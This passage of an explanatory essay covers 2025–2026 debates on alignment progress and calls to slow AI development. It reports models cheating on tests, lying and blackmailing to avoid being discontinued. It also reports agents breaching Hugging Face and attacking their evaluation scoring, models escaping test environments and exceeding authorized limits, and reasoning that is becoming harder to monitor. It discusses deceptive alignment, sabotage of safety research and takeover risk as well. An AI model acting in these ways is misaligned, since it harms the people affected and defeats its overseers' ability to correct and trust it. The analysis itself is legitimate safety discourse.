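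The August paper itself suggests that alignment could fall behind. Its agents could test a method in about half an hour of training because the faults showed up quickly in small models. More serious faults might appear only after a system has worked on a task for days. A three-day test would take as long as 144 half-hour training runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

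Kirgis and colleagues' results could support the opposite conclusion, because capabilities research also includes open-ended questions, and poor judgment would slow work on them. The researchers say they don't know how much of the development of leading AI systems depends on such questions and how much consists of improving a known score.

The share of alignment work that is open-ended could greatly affect how long a developer would have to pause. In the earlier example, alignment needed 20 years of human research and superintelligence needed ten. If 30% of the alignment work and 10% of the capabilities work is open-ended and stays at human speed, and automation makes the rest ten times faster, superintelligence takes 1.9 years and alignment takes 7.4. The developer would then have to pause for 5.5 years. If the open-ended share were 10% in both fields, alignment would take 3.8 years and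 the pause would be 1.9 years. The experiments of 2026 don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

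## How confidence changed among the people building AI, late 2025 to late 2026

Early in 2026, some alignment researchers thought the problem was turning out to be easier than they had feared. By the end of November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief executive and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board had all called for slower progress. All three expected AI systems to help with alignment, and none had concluded that it was impossible, but they worried about how little time there might be to use that help.

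### Why some researchers became more optimistic

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the AI safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes any more progress on alignment.

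A change that large would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to race. In the earlier model, someone who puts the chance of misaligned superintelligence at 40 to 50% should seek a halt if the halt has at least an 18 to 25% chance of success. If they put the chance of misalignment at 5 to 8%, the halt would need at least a 64 to 71% chance of success. Dalrymple wasn't estimating the risk of a race, so these figures only show how much the decision depends on being right about alignment.

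Pretraining is one reason for the new optimism. As late as 2019, prominent AI researchers were debating whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. Many leading systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about human values. Pretraining on human writing gives a language model some grasp of honesty and harm before its developers begin to shape its behavior.

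This makes it easier to tell a model what its developers want, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, since deceiving people well also requires an understanding of honesty.

Garriga-Alonso's other reason is that AI has improved gradually. He doesn't expect any new model to give its owner a decisive advantage, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far followed a smooth trend. Developers can therefore fail many times and learn from each failure, while Yudkowsky expected them to get only one try.

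Advocates of racing can't easily use this argument. Aschenbrenner wanted America to hurry because he thought a lead of months could be decisive. If Garriga-Alonso is right, alignment is easier than Aschenbrenner feared, but a country also gains less by being first.

Leike, who now led Anthropic's alignment science team, was more optimistic about alignment in January than he had ever been. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that his main worry had been reinforcement learning. Companies were using far more of it to turn language models into agents, and many researchers had expected this to produce deceptive systems with goals of their own. The first results alarmed him. Early models cheated on programming tests and lied, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being discontinued. He wrote an internal memo about the danger in 2025, but soon decided it "didn't age well".

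He changed his mind because of automated audits of the kind that Chen and colleagues later used. Anthropic's models from May, September and November 2025 did progressively better in these audits, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced blackmail and similar behavior to almost nothing.

A model might do well in an audit only because it recognizes the test. Leike's team found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize tests, and removed the data. The final model recognized tests less often and also behaved better. Leike concluded that test awareness accounted for only a small part of the improvement, though he couldn't say whether this was true of other companies' models.

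He also thought that a human-level automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code and did most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they were right, the tools made their staff at least 11 to 33% more productive, which is useful but far below the tenfold speed-up in the earlier example.

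Leike acknowledged that AI might be poor at research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. He suggested letting models try many ideas and then asking them to repeat the most interesting results. One reader of the post doubted that developers could isolate taste in this way. A model that writes a program makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to mention, so a reviewer checking its judgment would have to check nearly everything. Kirgis and colleagues' agents later abandoned good ideas on weak evidence, which supported this objection.

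Leike put his reservation in his title. He wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models did. His team had spent much of 2025 trying to supervise difficult fuzzy tasks, made little progress, and didn't really know why. He considered the alignment of superintelligence unsolved, and warned that AI might soon improve so fast that there wouldn't be much time to solve it.

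The computer scientist Boaz Barak was less willing to count on an automated researcher. In his March 2026 post, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he agreed that models had become better aligned as they became more capable, but argued that the stakes were rising faster. He thought alignment would require many rounds of experiments, which AI could help with but not replace. He also expected companies to keep giving AI more consequential work, including capabilities research, while they waited for it to solve alignment.

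Barak thought the best news was that models had not shown very significant scheming or collusion. Developers could therefore use models to monitor other models, and alignment kept improving even after people could no longer supervise everything themselves. He warned that researchers would have to keep checking that this remained true.

### Hubinger on the part that lies ahead

Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. In November 2025 he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he had written for colleagues. He agreed that most current models were "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection and those a typical person would reach, he would probably pick Claude's.

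But Hubinger didn't think this revealed much about superintelligence. Like Leike, he pointed out that researchers could still understand what their models did, and so could tell whether a change in training had worked.

He was also concerned that a model might behave well whenever people could check and badly when they couldn't. Models had already done this in experiments, but they were easy to catch because they wrote their intentions in their reasoning. Early in 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible causes, and he now reviewed them:

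| Possible cause of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | Increasingly unlikely; lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks creates an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Has hardly been tested; still the most worrying |

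A persona is a character that a language model plays. Hubinger thinks the misaligned personas seen so far resemble the villainous robots of fiction, which a fairly weak model can imitate. A more capable model could imitate a real superintelligence, including one clever enough to hide its aims. Training might then favor that persona because it performs better, and methods that catch today's misaligned personas might miss it.

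The third cause could arise in a model like the one in Aschenbrenner's example, which learns to run a business for profit. Money, influence and staying in operation all help, so training encourages the model to seek them. With enough training, the model may become an agent that pursues long-term goals. Such an agent has a reason to behave well during training, because bad behavior might lead its developers to change its goals. Further training would then have no bad behavior to correct.

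An optimist who commented on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thought Hubinger was ignoring good evidence. The commenter argued that developers had built highly intelligent systems that didn't behave like ruthless optimizers, and that it would take a great deal of selection by reinforcement learning to overcome such a benign starting point. This argument is strong for the systems of 2025. How well it applies to later ones depends on how much companies train them on long tasks, and Hubinger thought that training had barely started.

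He called automating alignment research "a very good plan", but thought people should still work on the hard problems themselves. He shared the familiar worries about aligning the first automated researcher and running out of time in a race. He also thought that AI might not have automated much of the research by the time the hard problems arrived, and that people who hadn't worked on those problems wouldn't know what to ask the automated researcher to do, or how well it was doing.

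Hubinger wanted to prepare by studying models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. He also favored interpretability. A more capable model will probably be better at acting aligned in a test, but it isn't clear that it will be better at not thinking about the act, so researchers may still be able to detect those thoughts.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

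The breach is mainly evidence about how companies trained and contained AI in 2026. Investigators could study what the agents had done and why, so the agents weren't beyond human understanding. Better isolation might have prevented them from organizing.

But the breach also has some bearing on superalignment, because the agents failed to apply values they had learned in one setting to another. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that the agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. Developers will have to rely on values carrying over to new settings when they supervise systems they can't fully check, and in July this failed in a much easier case. Researchers may be able to fix that failure, but they can't yet assume that good behavior will generalize.

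The breach also made Barak's best piece of news less reassuring. Having AI agents monitor each other is riskier if hundreds of them can cooperate on something their developers never approved. Agents that attack the system that scores them are a particular problem for automated alignment research, because the most successful experiments of 2026 depended on scores.

Other companies had similar incidents on a smaller scale. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes three that Anthropic disclosed in July. Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside evaluators and entered real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and mistakes in setting up the environments contributed to the incidents.

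Moody (2026) objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the word "rogue" makes software sound human and obscures what went wrong. He is right that people chose to run these tests and set some of them up badly. Their mistakes explain how the agents got out, but not why the agents then did things nobody had asked for.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees a closer connection to the long-term danger. In November he gave a series of public lectures, which the interviewer Rob Wiblin introduced and republished. As Christiano and Wiblin present it, the breach followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take full control. Those differences are large, so the comparison is better evidence that agents can organize themselves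 than that they will seek power. Nobody knows how likely a more capable system would be to treat people as obstacles or try to take full control.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, in early September. That week Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI was losing some of its ability to monitor models like Astra.

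OpenAI had relied mostly on reading the model's chain of thought. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up.

Pachocki gives three causes for the decline:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which puts indirect pressure on the reasoning too.
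- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can also solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

He also says Astra is significantly better aligned than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims may be true, but if OpenAI can see less of what Astra is thinking, it has weaker grounds for saying how well aligned Astra is.

This is more relevant to superalignment than the breach, because people supervising a superintelligence will need a way to check it without understanding all its work. At least two of the three causes should become stronger as AI improves. Aschenbrenner had suggested readable reasoning as a safety limit for the intelligence explosion, and OpenAI was already finding it hard to preserve. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to recover some of what they have lost, for instance by training monitors that can examine the model's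 internal activity as well as its words. Until they do, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

Later in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

That was a failure of present training. The tests caught it, so it is weak evidence about systems whose failures people can't recognize. But it came eight months after Leike's encouraging results, and it does count against the idea that simple fixes had nearly dealt with ordinary misbehavior. Leike's audits and OpenAI's tests covered different models and situations, so they don't contradict each other. Still, automated alignment research would involve a lot of unsupervised work, and a model that does well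 in one kind of audit may fail a basic requirement for that work.

### Automating alignment research while slowing down

Pachocki published his essay when OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. They still delegated very little high-level planning to AI. Pachocki expected progress to continue at this speed until AI was improving itself, and he didn't think anyone was prepared for the result.

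He proposed that companies both direct their increasingly automated research toward alignment and monitoring and slow down whenever they lacked confidence in those methods. He wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards for continued development. Until such standards were in place, he hoped companies would slow down voluntarily. In his view, "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

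Pachocki still depends on automated research. He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI generalizes from its training, and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also thinks alignment has usually advanced along with capabilities. RLHF made chatbots more useful and better behaved, and the work that produced reasoning models also made it possible to monitor their reasoning.

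This gives him a reason to keep making AI more capable, though not as fast as possible. He thinks the best argument for speed is defense, because other people will build dangerous AI, or use AI to attack computer networks and create new pathogens, and stronger aligned AI could help protect against them. Even so, he calls it absurd to race "at all costs" once you understand the stakes.

In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the warning but thought it left the old plan largely in place, because Pachocki is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers. Mowshowitz points out that these systems need skills very close to those AI needs to improve itself. Pachocki had written that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but considered self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. Mowshowitz would have preferred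 AI that was better at mathematics, or medicine, and worse at AI research.

Mowshowitz's criticism is fair, because a company that slows down only when it loses confidence may already have built most of what it needs for an intelligence explosion. But if Pachocki is right that nobody can develop a theory of generalization without better AI, a company that avoided building AI research skills altogether would also lose its best chance of solving alignment.

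Three days after Pachocki's essay appeared, Hubinger publicly confirmed that people at Anthropic really believed AI might kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, had just resigned and warned of the same danger. Exame's *Cientista do Claude diz que IA pode acabar com a humanidade* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve it.

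An hour later he clarified that he considered the risk from current models low. He was worried about superintelligence that might emerge from AI improving itself, which was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. This is consistent with what he wrote in November 2025. He still thought the hard part of alignment was yet to come, but he now expected to reach it sooner.

### Amodei's speed limit

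Amodei had argued since 2024 that democracies should keep a lead over China in AI. On September 12, 2026, he called for companies to slow down enough for safety to keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable and no better aligned, might take control of vast numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

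Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous models. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks "an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

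Aschenbrenner also wanted to hurry at first and slow down once there were better systems to study. Amodei in effect thinks it is now time to slow down.

His plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, so that others could verify the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part, and Altman said OpenAI would too.

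On November 30, in a sequel, Amodei proposed legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main provisions:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop a more advanced one.
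- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced their models further.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It is meant to keep the loop of AI building better AI from accelerating beyond human control, and to give people time to study each model first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the proposal, Anthropic had already adopted a version in which a new model that advances the state of the art can't do research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work.

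That exception would give alignment a small head start. If a new model sped up alignment research tenfold, it would do four or five months of research at human speed in 14 days, and 1.6 to 2.5 years' worth in 60 to 90 days. If capabilities research stopped during each wait, four waits of 90 days would nearly cover the ten-year gap between alignment and superintelligence in the earlier example. But it wouldn't stop, because people and older models could continue it, so alignment would gain less.

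The exception also carries a risk, because it allows a new model to begin safety research when its developers know least about it. A scheming model would have more reason to sabotage safety research than any other work. Anthropic could reduce this risk by giving the new model only safety tasks whose results people could check directly.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In early 2025, when he was imagining a two-year lead, he had talked about spending six months on safety, about four times as long as this delay.

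Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. This is the main gap in Amodei's case. He has said what he would do with another year or two, but not what evidence about alignment would make him stop.

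### Christiano's case for slowing down first

Christiano thinks there may be much less than a year or two left. In an interview published on November 16, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. In his lectures, he said that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make an eventual takeover "something like a coin flip". He acknowledged that such figures are his judgment and that no quantitative model supports them.

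Christiano is doubtful about the available methods. Developers train models to get high scores, and models increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He calls the proposed fixes "promising but partial".

Patel's introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarizes Christiano's view of the alternatives. Better grading and fixes for cheating should help for the next few generations of models, but no single approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together might do better if they don't all fail for the same reason. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion.

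This is still the plan that OpenAI announced in 2023 and Aschenbrenner tied to a race, but Christiano doesn't treat it as a reason to hurry. Patel summarizes his advice as pausing algorithmic progress until companies can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, and American companies couldn't slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano himself doubted that companies' risk assessments and governance were mature enough for them to notice the trouble in time.

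Aschenbrenner wanted companies to improve their security while they raced, but Christiano wants them to improve it before they race. He thinks that if companies can't yet slow down safely during an intelligence explosion, they should delay it until they can.

A pause for security also has a clearer end than a pause until somebody has solved alignment, because experts can test whether a company's defenses would stop a determined thief. The security pause might last long enough to use up a lead of 6 to 12 months. But a lead that a rival can steal gives a country little advantage, so the country gives up less by pausing than it first appears.

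### Who disagreed about slowing down

In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The change has a reasonable motive, because less careful companies may overtake one that stops alone. But if leading companies are usually within a few months of each other, a rule that requires a significant lead will rarely apply. The six-week delay in November shows that Anthropic was willing to give up some time anyway, though far less than a pause might take.

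Other companies' leaders had different ideas of what slowing down meant. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk supported Amodei but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead choose not to release new capabilities. This would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't slow the intelligence explosion that Christiano and Hubinger fear inside a company's own data centers.

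Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of a model for safety and security reasons. His example supports the view that companies can respond to problems one at a time. This approach works best for faults a company can find before release, like the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It would help less if a company missed the fault, or if the danger arose before anyone was considering a release.

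Google kept up its pace, with four new versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and November 18, by Freedom Bunker's count. The same account quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objected that Amodei wrote a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expected the rules to protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic has an interest in rules that its rivals would have to follow, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real.

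Some members of Congress thought Amodei was asking for too little. Representative Ro Khanna wanted to ban AI that improves itself and make companies liable for harm their systems cause, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

President Trump refused to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. But he also signed a voluntary accord with six American companies on internal controls and outside auditors, and agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement requires anyone to slow down, although the channel could make it easier to discuss a slowdown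 later.

Fear of China influenced almost everyone's position. Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against model theft. These measures could give America more time for safety work, but they also make his offer of cooperation less attractive to China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance.

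Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead. Mowshowitz also thought the lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei's estimate of a 6 to 12 month lead supports a short delay more clearly than a long one, unless China slows down too. Mowshowitz therefore wanted Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. In that case, Amodei's fear of authoritarian states building AI first would no longer apply, so he would have to base his objection on the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely.
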